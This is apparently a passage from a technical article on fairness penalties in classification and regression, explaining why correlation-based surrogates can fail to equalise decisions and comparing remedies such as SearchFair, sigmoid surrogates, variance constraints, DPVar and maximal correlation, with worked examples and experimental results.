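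Flexible models add a second problem. Suppose there are 100 people in each group and the average logits differ by 0.3. The model can close that difference by raising the logit of one person in the lower group from 2 to 32, because 30 / 100 = 0.3. No decision changes, since that person was already above the threshold. If the person has Y = 1, the logistic loss even falls, from 0.13 to almost zero. A model that can change one person's score without affecting others can easily satisfy the constraint this way, and only regularisation, a penalty on the model's complexity, discourages it.

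Lohaus and colleagues tested this on 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples from the Adult income data. Their classifier used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a person by similarity to training examples and can draw very irregular boundaries. Tightening the tolerance of the covariance constraint had no effect on the decision gap when regularisation was weak, but reduced it when regularisation was stronger.

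A larger comparison used up to 10,000 training examples and a tolerance of zero, with each run repeated ten times. The table gives test results for some of the datasets. The score gap is the difference between the groups' average scores, and each cell shows the value without the constraint, then with it.

| Data and model | Score gap | Decision gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, RBF kernel | 0.52 → 0.02 | 21 → 20 |
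| CelebA, linear | 0.51 → 0.02 | 25 → 21 |
| Dutch census, RBF kernel | 0.50 → 0.07 | 16 → 13 |
| Dutch census, linear | 0.59 → 0.03 | 17 → 3 |

On Adult, the constraint reduced the linear measure nearly to zero but barely changed the gap in decisions. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with descriptive tags, the task is to predict whether the person is smiling, and the gap stayed at 21 points even with a linear model. The constraint did work well for the linear model on the Dutch census data, which predicts whether someone has a high-income occupation.

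These results depend partly on how the researchers chose the other settings, such as the regularisation strength. They picked the most accurate combination, which favours complex models. In a supplementary test they instead chose the fairest setting whose accuracy was at least 90% of the best. The constrained models then became as fair as the alternatives on most datasets, though linear models on CelebA still failed. Lohaus and colleagues regard this as a weak defence of the constraint, because it is unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings closed the gap. This distinction matters less to a developer, because selecting models by their decision gap helps in either case. Selecting them by accuracy and correlation can leave a 20-point gap unnoticed.

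### Searching for the weight that closes the decision gap

As a remedy, Lohaus and colleagues propose SearchFair, which keeps a smooth penalty but chooses its weight, λ, using the gap between the groups' decisions. The penalty is signed, so increasing λ first shrinks the gap and then reverses it. The algorithm trains one model at λ = 0 and one at λ = 1, and checks that their decision gaps have opposite signs. It then trains a model at the midpoint, keeps the half of the interval in which the sign changes, and repeats. After ten halvings the interval is about 0.001 wide.

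The method needs the gap to change continuously with λ, since a sudden jump could skip over zero. Lohaus and colleagues prove continuity under conditions that include a strongly convex objective and almost nobody scoring exactly at the threshold. A neural network's objective is not strongly convex, so for neural networks the search is only a heuristic. The proof allows any convex penalty for which some values of λ give a positive gap and others a negative one. Their penalty uses hinge functions, which bound the decision gap from above or below.

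SearchFair reduced a linear model's decision gap on CelebA to 2 points, while the error rate rose from 16% to 19%. This fair model still had a score gap of 0.42, whereas the unfair model had almost no score gap but a decision gap of 21 points. Adding a correlation penalty to the fair model would therefore change its scores to remove a difference that does not harm its decisions.

Parity raised the error rate on other datasets. On Adult, SearchFair and the linear models under the covariance constraint both had an error rate of 24%, the same as predicting a low income for everyone. On data about crime in 1,994 US communities, the gap fell from 65 points to 1 with a linear model, but the error rate rose from 16% to 33%, close to the 34% of a constant prediction. The search closes the gap only on the examples it uses. On the COMPAS data, the gap on new examples was still 7 points with the RBF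 kernel.

### How far a surrogate is from the decision

Developers would like a small score gap to guarantee a small decision gap. Lohaus and colleagues examine a bound from earlier work, in which the decision gap is at most the score gap plus a term for how far each group's scores lie, on average, from −1 and +1. That term is hard to control during training, and once a developer can compute it from the finished model, they can also compute the decision gap directly.

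Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, write the relation as an exact identity. Let φ be the surrogate, the function of the logit that training uses in place of the decision. Then

decision gap = surrogate gap + [average of 1(t > 0) − φ(t) in group 1] − [the same average in group 0]

They call the last two terms together the surrogate-fairness gap. If φ is the probability in the first example above, the average of decision minus probability is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 in group B and 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 in group A. The difference, 0.5, is the whole decision gap, and the penalty does not act on any of it.

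With an unbounded surrogate such as the logit, people far from the decision boundary can dominate this remainder, because an extreme logit inflates the average but still counts as only one decision. To look for such people, Yao and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to three datasets and drew box plots of the signed distance from the boundary. In these plots, 7.61% of the points were outliers on Adult, 5.12% on COMPAS and 0.82% on Bank Marketing, where the task is to predict who will open a term deposit. The classifiers predicted the positive class for almost all of them. These percentages do not measure the outliers' influence, which also depends on their distances from the boundary and on how unevenly they are split between the groups. In an example from Bendekgey and Sudderth, which Yao and colleagues cite, adding one extreme point to an artificial dataset dramatically moved the constrained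 classifier's boundary.

Yao and colleagues' remedy is a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns a logit into a probability, with an adjustable steepness w:

φ(t) = σ(w · t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · t))

Its value stays between 0 and 1, so an extreme logit counts as at most one person, and a larger w brings the curve closer to the yes-or-no decision. In the first example, w = 1 gives the ordinary probability and a surrogate gap of zero. Steeper curves expose the difference:

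| Steepness w | Average of φ, group A | Average of φ, group B | Surrogate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

But the slope of the curve at group A's logit falls from 0.55 at w = 4 to 0.02 at w = 16. At w = 16, the penalty measures the gap accurately, but its gradient is so small that it hardly moves the scores. Yao and colleagues tried w = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and kept the value with the smallest gap on validation data.

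The formula assumes a threshold at a logit of zero. For another threshold t*, the surrogate should be σ(w · (t − t*)), or it will match the groups around zero instead of around t*. A developer who later changes the threshold has to retrain the classifier.

### What the sigmoid guarantees

Yao and colleagues state that if the surrogate gap is at most ε, and φ is within γ of the actual decision, 0 or 1, for every person, then the decision gap is at most ε/2 + γ. In their proof, they treat the surrogate as symmetric around zero, with φ(−t) = −φ(t), but a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1 does not have this symmetry. For example, if every φ is 0.99 or 0.01 and the classifier accepts 50% of one group and 40% of the other, the surrogate averages are 0.5 and 0.402, so ε = 0.098 and γ = 0.01. The stated bound is then 0.059, but the decision gap is 0.10.

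The correct bound follows directly from the identity above. If φ differs from the decision by at most γ for each person, each group's average differs by at most γ, so

|decision gap| ≤ ε + 2γ

which is 0.118 in this case. The printed version holds if the surrogate is rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

People near the threshold weaken the guarantee because φ is close to 0.5 for them, so it can differ from their 0-or-1 decision by up to 0.5. If 10% of each group are near the threshold, they add up to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10 to the bound. A steeper curve gives fewer people a φ close to 0.5, but it also removes the gradient for everyone else. The guarantee is tightest when nearly all scores are in the flat parts of the curve, where the penalty can no longer change them.

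Yao and colleagues compared the surrogates on linear classifiers, training on 70% of each dataset, tuning on 5% and testing on the rest. The table gives mean test results.

| Data | Measure | No penalty | Linear | Sigmoid, w tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision gap | 0.182 | 0.060 | 0.029 |
| | Accuracy | 83.8% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Bank Marketing | Decision gap | 0.192 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
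| | Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.2% | 88.9% |
| COMPAS | Decision gap | 0.281 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| | Accuracy | 66.6% | 63.6% | 62.7% |

The linear penalty, which is equivalent to a covariance penalty, closed between two-thirds and six-sevenths of the gap on these datasets. On Adult, the sigmoid halved the remaining gap and lowered accuracy by half a point. That reduction in the gap is larger than the standard deviations of 0.020 and 0.010. On COMPAS, the sigmoid's improvement of 0.009 is well within the standard deviations of about 0.02.

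The Bank Marketing figures are the least certain. The smaller age group has 1,978 people, so about 495 were in the test set. If one in ten of them received a positive prediction, the standard error of that rate would be 1.3 points, close to the reported gap of 1.4. The validation set held only about 100 members of this group, so the choice of w was based on little data. The sigmoid is a sensible default for a fixed threshold, but this experiment supports a clear advantage for it on only one dataset.

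Yao and colleagues also propose a correction that works with any surrogate. During training, they multiply one group's surrogate by a factor b, chosen so that the surrogate gap equals the current decision gap:

(average of φ in group 1) − b · (average of φ in group 0) = decision gap

The method recomputes b after each round of training until b settles. On the linear surrogate, this lowered the gap from 0.060 to 0.053 on Adult and from 0.039 to 0.035 on COMPAS. On the tuned sigmoid, it raised the gap on Adult from 0.029 to 0.037. The method drops the correction if b is not positive, and the sign of b can depend on which group is labeled group 1. In the first example above, b is 2.25 if group A is group 1 and −0.25 if group B is.

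### Matching the spread as well as the average

A sigmoid serves one threshold. Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, wanted parity at every threshold, because someone could otherwise discriminate by choosing the threshold strategically. They ask that for every t,

|P(R > t | S = 1) − P(R > t | S = 0)| ≤ Δ

so Δ is the largest decision gap that any threshold could produce. In the second example above, Δ is 0.16, and in the first it is 0.5. Δ is zero only when the score and the attribute are independent.

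Olfat and Aswani replaced the yes-or-no decisions in this condition with straight-line upper bounds. The threshold cancelled out, and what remained was a limit on the gap in average scores, the same constraint that Zafar and colleagues had reached through covariance. Taken literally, the straight-line bounds cannot be satisfied for any Δ below 1, so the limit is a setting to tune and does not carry a guarantee. They added a limit on the difference in variance. For a linear score w·x + b, the variance within a group is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of that group's features, so the extra constraint is

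−c ≤ wᵀ(Σ₁ − Σ₀)w ≤ c

The developer chooses the tolerance c. This constraint makes the problem non-convex, because the variance gap can curve upwards in some directions of w and downwards in others. The algorithm splits the matrix Σ₁ − Σ₀ into its positive and negative parts, replaces the part that causes the non-convexity with a linear approximation, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats from the new solution. It converges to a local optimum, which may not be the best one.

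The tests used 6,497 wines, with colour as the "sensitive" attribute, and 1,000 German credit applicants, comparing renters with homeowners. Adding the variance constraint to the one on averages lowered Δ further on both datasets, with little loss in how well the scores ranked examples by the true label. Both datasets are small, and the wine data involve no people, so the results support the claim that the optimisation works more than any claim about social data.

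Matching variances would remove the whole gap in the second example, because an average and a variance determine a normal distribution. It would also detect the difference in the first example, where the variances are 0 and 0.09. A gradient-based penalty could include the term λ₂ · (v₁ − v₀)², where v₁ and v₀ are the two variances. Its gradient for each score is proportional to the score's distance from its group's average. In the first example, group A's scores all equal their average and get no gradient, so the term squeezes group B's scores together. This equalizes the variances by discarding information about group B, unless the prediction loss separates the members of group A.

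Two groups can have the same mean and variance of scores and still receive unequal decisions. Suppose half of group A scores 0.2 and half scores 0.6, while 80% of group B scores 0.3 and 20% scores 0.8. Both groups have a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.04, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Adding a penalty on the third moment would detect this difference but miss others, which is why some penalties compare whole distributions.

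### Why this does not contradict the consistency result

Song and colleagues prove that minimising a logistic loss plus a signed covariance leads to the best decisions for demographic parity. Here "best" means that the decisions minimise the error rate plus λ times a signed measure of the decision gap, for a λ that the developer fixes in advance. This does not imply that the decision gap is zero when the covariance is zero, so the theorem is consistent with the failures above.

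An example with four equally common types of people shows the difference. As before, η is the probability that Y = 1 and g is the probability that S = 1, both given a person's features, and p = 0.5.

| Type | η | g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

The ideal score is η − λ · (g − p), as given earlier, and the threshold is 0.5. Positive gaps favour the group with S = 1.

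| λ | Types accepted | Decision gap (points) | Gap in average logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 40 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 1, 2, 3 | 20 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 1, 3 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.89 | 1, 3, 4 | −20 | 0.00 |

Every row is optimal for its own λ, by the theorem. The decisions reach parity at λ = 0.6, where the average logits still differ. When the covariance reaches zero, the decisions favour the other group by 20 points. With an absolute covariance penalty, increasing the weight further leaves the model there, as explained earlier. A developer would find λ = 0.6 by measuring decisions across a sweep, but not by training until the correlation disappears.

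The theorem also assumes a fully flexible model. A linear model usually cannot produce η − λ · (g − p) for everyone, and its errors may fall unevenly on the two groups. Even so, flexible models did worst in Lohaus and colleagues' experiments.

The reason is that the theorem concerns the whole population, where people with the same features can have different outcomes. In a training sample, often no two people have exactly the same features, and a fully flexible model can treat each person separately. Then η is simply that person's own label, g is that person's own group, and the ideal score becomes Y − λ · (S − 0.5). With λ = 0.4:

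| Person | Formula | Logit after training | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1, S = 1 | 0.8 | 1.39 | accept |
| Y = 0, S = 0 | 0.2 | −1.39 | refuse |
| Y = 1, S = 0 | 1.2 | rises without limit | accept |
| Y = 0, S = 1 | −0.2 | falls without limit | refuse |

For every λ below 1, each person gets the decision that matches their label, so the decision gap on the training data stays equal to the gap in base rates. The model can still lower the covariance without limit by moving the scores of the last two kinds of people further from the threshold, on the side where they already are. An absolute penalty stops this once the covariance is zero, but the decisions are the same.

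This is an extreme case of the limit on λ that Song and colleagues derive, which shrinks to zero as outcomes become certain. They avoid the limit in one simulation by using an exponential prediction loss, but every outcome in that simulation was uncertain. For a training example with Y = 0, the exponential loss is eᵗ, which vanishes as the logit t falls, while the linear fairness term keeps decreasing if S = 1. Switching to exponential loss therefore does not solve the problem for a model that can memorise its training data.

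Regularisation helps because it forces people with similar features to have similar scores. The estimates of η and g then fall between 0 and 1 again, and the penalty cannot lower the covariance by changing only a few people's scores. That fits the experiment on 1,000 Adult examples, where the covariance constraint affected decisions only when the regularisation was strong.

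## Continuous and many-valued attributes: zero correlation with strong dependence

With two groups, a zero correlation at least guarantees equal average scores. With three or more groups, or with an attribute such as age or income, it does not guarantee even that. The possible conditions on the score R and the attribute S then form three levels:

| Condition | Formula | What follows for decisions |
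|---|---|---|
| Zero correlation | E[R·S] = E[R]·E[S] | Nothing for any particular value of S |
| Mean independence | E[R \| S = s] = E[R] for every s | Equal rates if the decision is a random draw with probability R, but not at a threshold |
| Independence | P(R ≤ r \| S = s) = P(R ≤ r) for every r and s | Equal rates at every threshold |

Independence implies mean independence, and mean independence implies zero correlation, but neither implication holds in reverse. If scores have the same distribution at every value of S, they also have the same average. Cov(R, S) equals the covariance between S and the average score at each value of S, so it is zero when that average is constant.

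Zero correlation means only that the best-fit line of the score against S is flat. Mean independence requires zero covariance between the score and every function of S, including S² and the indicator for S > 65. With two groups, every function of S is linear, so the two conditions are equivalent.

The probability of a yes determines the whole distribution of a yes-or-no decision, so mean independence from S is equivalent to full independence. Zero correlation is still a weaker condition when S has more than two values.

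### A score that depends only on age

Suppose ages are spread uniformly from 18 to 78 and the score is the squared distance from 48, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

R = ((S − 48) / 30)²

Age S completely determines the score, which is 1 at ages 18 and 78 and 0 at age 48. The variable u = (S − 48)/30 is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, and the score is u². The covariance between u and the score is E[u³] − E[u²]·E[u]. Both terms are zero because u is distributed symmetrically around zero, so the correlation between age and score is exactly zero. It is −0.97 among people under 48 and +0.97 among people over 48, and these opposite trends cancel over the full age range.

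With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts everyone whose age differs from 48 by more than 30 × √0.5, or 21.2 years. This means it accepts people under about 27 or over about 69 and rejects everyone in between.

An auditor who compares the average age of accepted and refused applicants finds 48 for both groups. Mean independence is not symmetric. Here the average age is the same at every score, but the average score changes with age, so comparing average scores across ages would reveal the problem.

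*Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019) gives a household insurance example of this. Policy cost depended on the home's floor area, its number of rooms and the age of the building. Floor area was a curved function of the policyholder's age, chosen so that the two had zero correlation. An ordinary neural network produced prices that followed a quadratic curve in the policyholder's age but had almost no correlation with it. Penalties that respond to curved dependence flattened the average price to about 226 euros at all ages and raised the squared error by about 10%.

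A correlation penalty can strengthen part of such a pattern. Suppose three equally large age groups, coded −1, 0 and 1, have average scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3. The covariance gradient is proportional to the distance from the average code, so the penalty lowers the youngest group's scores, raises the oldest group's and does not change the middle group's. If equal changes to any group's scores increase the prediction loss equally, the covariance reaches zero at averages of 0.45, 0.2 and 0.45. The gap between the oldest and middle groups has then grown from 0.1 to 0.25.

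### Rank correlations

Rank correlations use the order of the values instead of the values themselves. Spearman's is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's is the share of pairs of people in which the older person has the higher score, minus the share in which the older person has the lower score. Both measure whether the score tends to rise or fall with the attribute, so neither detects a symmetric U-shaped relationship.

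Five people from the age example show why:

| Age | 18 | 33 | 48 | 63 | 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Rank of score | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The ranks have the same symmetry as the scores, so Spearman's correlation is zero. Of the ten pairs, two are tied on score, and the score rises with age in four and falls in four, so Kendall's correlation is also zero.

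Rank correlations do help when a few extreme scores distort the averages. In the earlier example where everyone in group A scored 0.49 and 95% of group B scored 0.51, the Pearson correlation was zero because the other 5% scored 0.11. For equal-sized groups, Spearman's correlation is 0.89, because ranks don't depend on how far below the rest those 5% scored. Rank correlations are also the same for probabilities and logits, because converting one to the other preserves the order.

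Rank-based measures are better suited to checking a classifier than to training one. Ranks change only when two scores swap places, so they have no useful gradient without a smooth approximation.

### Categories coded as numbers

A dataset may store ethnicity or region as 1, 2 and 3. If the three groups are equally large and the classifier selects 50%, 20% and 50% of them, the correlation between code and decision is zero. Renumbering the groups so that the disadvantaged one comes first changes the order of the rates to 20%, 50% and 50% and raises the correlation to 0.25. The decisions are the same in both cases, so a correlation with an arbitrary code is not a meaningful measure of fairness.

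Fractional codes can have the same problem. Buyl and colleagues consider a dataset that records gender as a percentage, with non-binary people at 50%. If people at 0% and 100% are equally numerous and have the same average score, the covariance is zero however badly the model treats those at 50%. They state that their own linear statistics have this limitation.

The remedy is one indicator per group: a variable S_k that is 1 for members of group k and 0 for everyone else. Its covariance with the score is

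Cov(R, S_k) = p_k · (m_k − m)

where p_k is the group's share of the population, m_k its average score and m the overall average. In the example, the decision's covariances with the three indicators are 0.033, −0.067 and 0.033. The penalty adds up their absolute values or squares. It is zero only if every group has the same average score, and the numbering no longer matters. As with two groups, small groups count for little unless the developer divides by p_k.

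A single number can summarise all the indicators. R-squared, written R² although it isn't the square of the score R, is the share of the score's variance that a linear regression on the indicators explains:

R² = Σ p_k · (m_k − m)² / Var(R)

The multiple correlation is the square root of R². For the decisions in the example, the numerator of R² is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01)/3 = 0.02 and the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so R² is 0.02/0.24, or about 0.083, and the multiple correlation is about 0.29.

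For a yes-or-no decision and a categorical attribute, the multiple correlation detects any dependence. A theorem in *Rényi Fair Inference* (Baharlouei, Nouiehed and colleagues, 2019) implies that in this case it equals the maximal correlation, which is zero only under independence. For a continuous score, an R² of zero guarantees only that the average score is the same in every group.

The same statistic can handle several sensitive attributes together, including numeric ones. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (2021) describes how Komiyama and co-workers used it in 2018 for regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. They regress every feature on the sensitive attributes and keep the residuals, the parts that the attributes do not explain. They then predict the outcome from the residuals and the attributes, limiting the attributes' share of the explained variance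 to a value between 0, which leaves only the residuals, and 1, which imposes no constraint. Unlike a model trained with a correlation penalty, this one needs each person's sensitive attributes at prediction time.

The residuals are uncorrelated with the attributes but can still depend on them nonlinearly. In the insurance example, regressing floor area on age would remove nothing, because the two are uncorrelated. Prices could follow the same curve in age even at a limit of 0.

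### Intersections

Penalising each attribute separately can leave a gap between their combinations. Suppose sex and race each have two values in a dataset, the four combinations are equally common, and the classifier selects these shares:

| | Race 0 | Race 1 | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex 0 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Sex 1 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The decision has zero correlation with sex and with race. A regression on both attributes also has an R² of zero, because it adds a sex effect to a race effect and both are zero. Yet two of the four combinations of sex and race have a selection rate 20 points below that of the other two.

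One solution is to add a third variable that equals 1 when the sex and race codes match and −1 when they differ. Its correlation with the decision is 0.2, so a penalty on it would act on the gap. Baharlouei and colleagues use the more general solution of merging the attributes into one with four values. This attribute needs an indicator for each value, because treating it as a number from 0 to 3 would repeat the coding error.

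They tested penalties on logistic regression with gender and marital status in German credit data, and with gender and race in the Adult income data. They measured the largest difference in selection rates between any two combinations of these attributes. With a Pearson or kernel-based penalty, this difference stopped shrinking beyond some penalty weight. A maximal-correlation penalty reduced it further. They attribute the plateau to nonlinear dependence. If the Pearson penalty coded the combined attribute as a single number, part of the plateau would come from that coding, and using an indicator for each combination would be a simpler remedy.

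The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. Five attributes with two values each give 32 combinations, so a batch of 256 contains about eight people from each if they are equally common. Developers may have to choose which combinations to protect during training and measure the rest on a larger dataset.

### Splitting age into bands

Banding turns a continuous attribute into a categorical one, to which the indicator method applies. It can make a U-shape visible, but the result depends on the cut points. In the age example with a threshold of 0.5:

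| Bands | Acceptance rates |
|---|---|
| 18–48, 48–78 | 29%, 29% |
| 18–28, 28–78 | 88%, 18% |
| 18–38, 38–58, 58–78 | 44%, 0%, 44% |
| Six ten-year bands | 88%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 88% |

A penalty computed on the two equal halves would be zero. With three bands, a penalty could equalise the band averages but still leave large differences within each band.

The choice of groups also matters on real data. In *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025), Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues trained an image classifier on 84,602 CelebA photographs of women to predict whether annotators had tagged the person "attractive". They call these tags biased and chose them for illustration. They compared two ways of dividing skin tone into four groups. The standard division uses fixed cut-offs for lightness and hue, while the other uses an algorithm that searches for the cut points that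 maximise the variance of selection rates between groups.

With the standard groups, one group had a clearly lower rate of positive predictions than the population. The algorithm found two such groups. One of the standard groups had a rate close to the average, but the corresponding group from the search was about 20 points below it.

A search for the largest differences will also find some that are due to chance, so the researchers applied the cut points from CelebA to a second set of 26,906 photographs. The variance between groups was 0.102, almost as high as the 0.105 from a new search on those photographs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

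The choice of groups also affected how well a correction worked. Shilova and colleagues adjusted the finished scores group by group, using skin tone at prediction time. The estimated maximal correlation between predictions and skin tone fell from 0.126 to 0.095 with the six groups of the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard classification of skin tone, and to 0.039 with six groups from the search. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to about 78% with either set of groups.

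More bands reduce the dependence on cut points but leave fewer people in each. Grari and colleagues split their test data into 50 equally large bands and averaged the absolute differences between the band averages and the overall average:

(1/50) Σ |mᵢ − m|

Their smallest dataset describes 1,994 US communities, so a 20% test set has only about eight communities per band. Even if the predictions were independent of the attribute, the measure would average about 0.28 standard deviations of the predictions (0.8/√8). With 7,000 test examples, this average falls to about 0.07.

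Bands also treat people near a cut point differently from their neighbours. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, give the avoidance of such threshold effects as a benefit of penalties for continuous attributes. A smoother alternative is to estimate the average score at each age from everyone of a similar age, with more weight on people closer to it. *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses this estimate, m(s), in the measure

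E |m(S) − m|

For the age example, the measure is 0.26, although the covariance is zero. With two groups, it equals 2p(1 − p) times the gap in average scores, where p is one group's share of the population. Despite its name, the measure is based on average scores, not decisions. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with the best settings, the squared estimation error shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/3) for bands and N^(−4/5) for smoothing, where N is the number of examples. A thousand times more data cuts the squared error by a factor of 100 with bands and about 250 with smoothing.

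### Adding powers of the attribute

Another approach uses linear regression with added columns such as age² and age³. In *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023) regress the score on powers of the attribute up to a chosen order and add up the absolute coefficients. At order 1, the result is |Cov(R, S)| / Var(S), the absolute slope of the best-fitting straight line, which is zero in the age example. At order 2, the regression fits the U-shape exactly.

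To show the effect of the order, they adjusted artificial data with the pattern 4·sin(x) + x² until their indicator was zero. Order 1 left most of the pattern, order 2 removed the x² term and left a wave, and order 3 removed nearly everything. So the developer decides which shapes to forbid, and a pattern that the chosen powers don't fit can remain.

The sum of coefficients depends on the attribute's units. In the age example, the sum is 1 if age is scaled to run from −1 to 1 and about 0.11 if age is in years, so the attribute needs a fixed scale before anyone compares results or sets a limit.

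### Penalising differences in the average directly

A more flexible method learns the average score at each value of the attribute instead of assuming a shape for it. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, do this for models that predict a number. They add α · DPVar to the mean squared error, where α is the penalty weight and

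DPVar = Var( E[R | S] )

This is the variance across people of the average prediction for their attribute value. It is zero exactly when the prediction is mean independent of the attribute. In the age example it is 4/45 (about 0.089), the whole variance of the score. With two groups it is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)², the squared covariance divided by the variance of S.

Few people share exactly the same age, and almost none share the same combination of ten numeric attributes, so the averages have to come from a model. In each training step:

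1. A second neural network, h, learns to predict the main model's current output from the sensitive attributes alone. Its prediction h(s) estimates the average output at s.
2. The main model takes a step that lowers both its prediction error and DPVar.

The fairness part of the gradient for one person's prediction is proportional to h(sᵢ) − μ, where μ is the overall average of h. A covariance penalty uses sᵢ − s̄ instead. In the age example, sᵢ − s̄ is −30 at age 18, 0 at 48 and +30 at 78. At the same ages, h(sᵢ) − μ is +0.67, −0.33 and +0.67, so the new penalty lowers the scores of the youngest and oldest people and raises those in the middle.

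The experiments used two ways of computing this gradient. The functional method uses the formula directly and treats h as fixed. The unrolled method runs several more training steps for h and differentiates through them, which takes more time and memory. Both need the attributes only during training.

### How the direct penalty compares

The comparison included an R² penalty and a penalty based on HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence. Petrulionyte and colleagues used linear kernels, which reduce HSIC to a sum of squared covariances between the prediction and the sensitive attributes. The results therefore do not show how an HSIC penalty with nonlinear kernels would perform.

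In an artificial problem with a known answer, one feature's average was a wave-shaped function of the attributes, with zero linear correlation with them. A second feature had the same average for all attribute values, but its spread varied. Mean independence requires dropping only the wave, while full independence also restricts the second feature. For a linear predictor, the paper's formulas give a mean squared error of 0.03 with no fairness requirement, 1.01 under mean independence and 6.01 under full independence.

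Across ten repetitions, the functional method stayed close to the best possible trade-off over almost the whole range, and the unrolled method did so over a shorter range. The R² and linear HSIC penalties did not remove the wave because it had no linear association for them to penalize. The experiment was designed to produce this failure, so it shows only that the failure can happen.

A larger benchmark used 21 public regression datasets, with 3 to 20 numeric columns in each standing in for sensitive attributes. Each method was scored on how often it had the lowest error among the methods that stayed within a limit on DPVar, and three limits were tested. The unrolled method won most often at all three. The functional method came second at the strictest and loosest limits, and a version of the smoothing measure narrowly beat it at the middle one. Win rates don't show how large the differences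 were, and the stand-in attributes are not claimed to be actually sensitive.

In the real-data example, the model predicts violent crime per person in the same 1,994 US communities from 72 features. The ten sensitive attributes are percentages describing each community's racial and age composition, foreign-born share and share with limited English. The table compares the two methods with the smoothing penalty, which had to compress the ten attributes into two. Each figure is the difference in mean squared error + w · DPVar on test data, so negative values favour the direct method. The brackets give the number of data splits, out of five, in which the direct method did better.

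| Weight w on DPVar | Functional method | Unrolled method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.010 (2) | +0.011 (1) |
| 0.5 | −0.036 (4) | −0.023 (4) |
| 2 | −0.143 (5) | −0.124 (5) |
| 10 | −0.025 (4) | +0.641 (0) |

At w = 2, the functional method lowered the squared error by 0.020 and DPVar by 0.062. The researchers do not claim statistical significance, because the five splits reuse the same communities and the p-value would be 0.0625 even if all five agreed. At w = 10, the largest available penalty was chosen for the unrolled method in every split, so a wider range of penalties might have improved its result.

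On this dataset, the linear HSIC penalty performed about as well as the two direct methods over most of the range. Its full search took 0.58 seconds, compared with 9.4 for the functional method and 46.6 for the unrolled one. Linear penalties are therefore a reasonable first attempt, even with ten numeric attributes, if the developer then checks the average score across each attribute's range.

These experiments cover only regression. DPVar can be computed in the same way on a classifier's probabilities, but the paper does not test this, and groups with equal average probabilities can still receive unequal decisions when the spread differs. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026), also for regression, requires every group to have the same share of predictions below each of a few chosen values. If one of those values is the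 decision threshold, the condition is demographic parity at that threshold, and the rest of the distribution can differ.

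## Penalties that detect nonlinear dependence

A penalty on average scores can be zero even when the spread or shape of the scores differs with the sensitive attribute. Some other measures of dependence are zero only if the score R and the attribute S are independent, so they can also detect these differences if the developer can estimate them well. The developer replaces the correlation in the training loss with one of these measures. As before, the developer computes it over everyone for demographic parity, and among people with the same true label for the error-rate criteria.

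### Maximal correlation

The maximal correlation, or HGR after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, is the largest correlation obtainable after transforming both variables by any functions f and g:

HGR(R, S) = max over f and g of Corr(f(R), g(S))

The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation is 0 only when the score and the attribute are independent, and it is 1 if some nonconstant function of the score always equals some function of the attribute. In the age example, the score is the rescaled squared distance of age from 48. Its Pearson correlation with age is 0, but its correlation with the squared distance is 1, so the maximal correlation is also 1.

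With two groups, the maximum has a simple formula in terms of q(R) = P(S = 1 | R), the probability that a person with score R belongs to group 1.

1. A function g(S) takes only two values, so it is a straight-line function of S and leaves the size of the correlation unchanged. Only f matters.
2. Scale f(R) to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its covariance with S is then E[f(R) · S], which equals E[f(R) · q(R)], because q(R) is the average of S among people with score R.
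3. That is the covariance between f(R) and q(R). It cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, 1 · sd(q(R)), and it reaches this value when f(R) is a rescaled q(R).
4. Dividing by sd(S) = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people with S = 1, and squaring gives

HGR² = Var(P(S = 1 | R)) / (p(1 − p))

In the example where group A scores 0.4 and group B scores 0.1 or 0.7, the score identifies the group. P(S = 1 | R) is 0 for half the people and 1 for the other half, so its variance is 0.25. Dividing by the variance of S, 0.5 × 0.5, gives a maximal correlation of 1, while the Pearson correlation is 0. For the two normal distributions with equal averages and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the Pearson correlation is again 0 and the maximal correlation is about 0.40.

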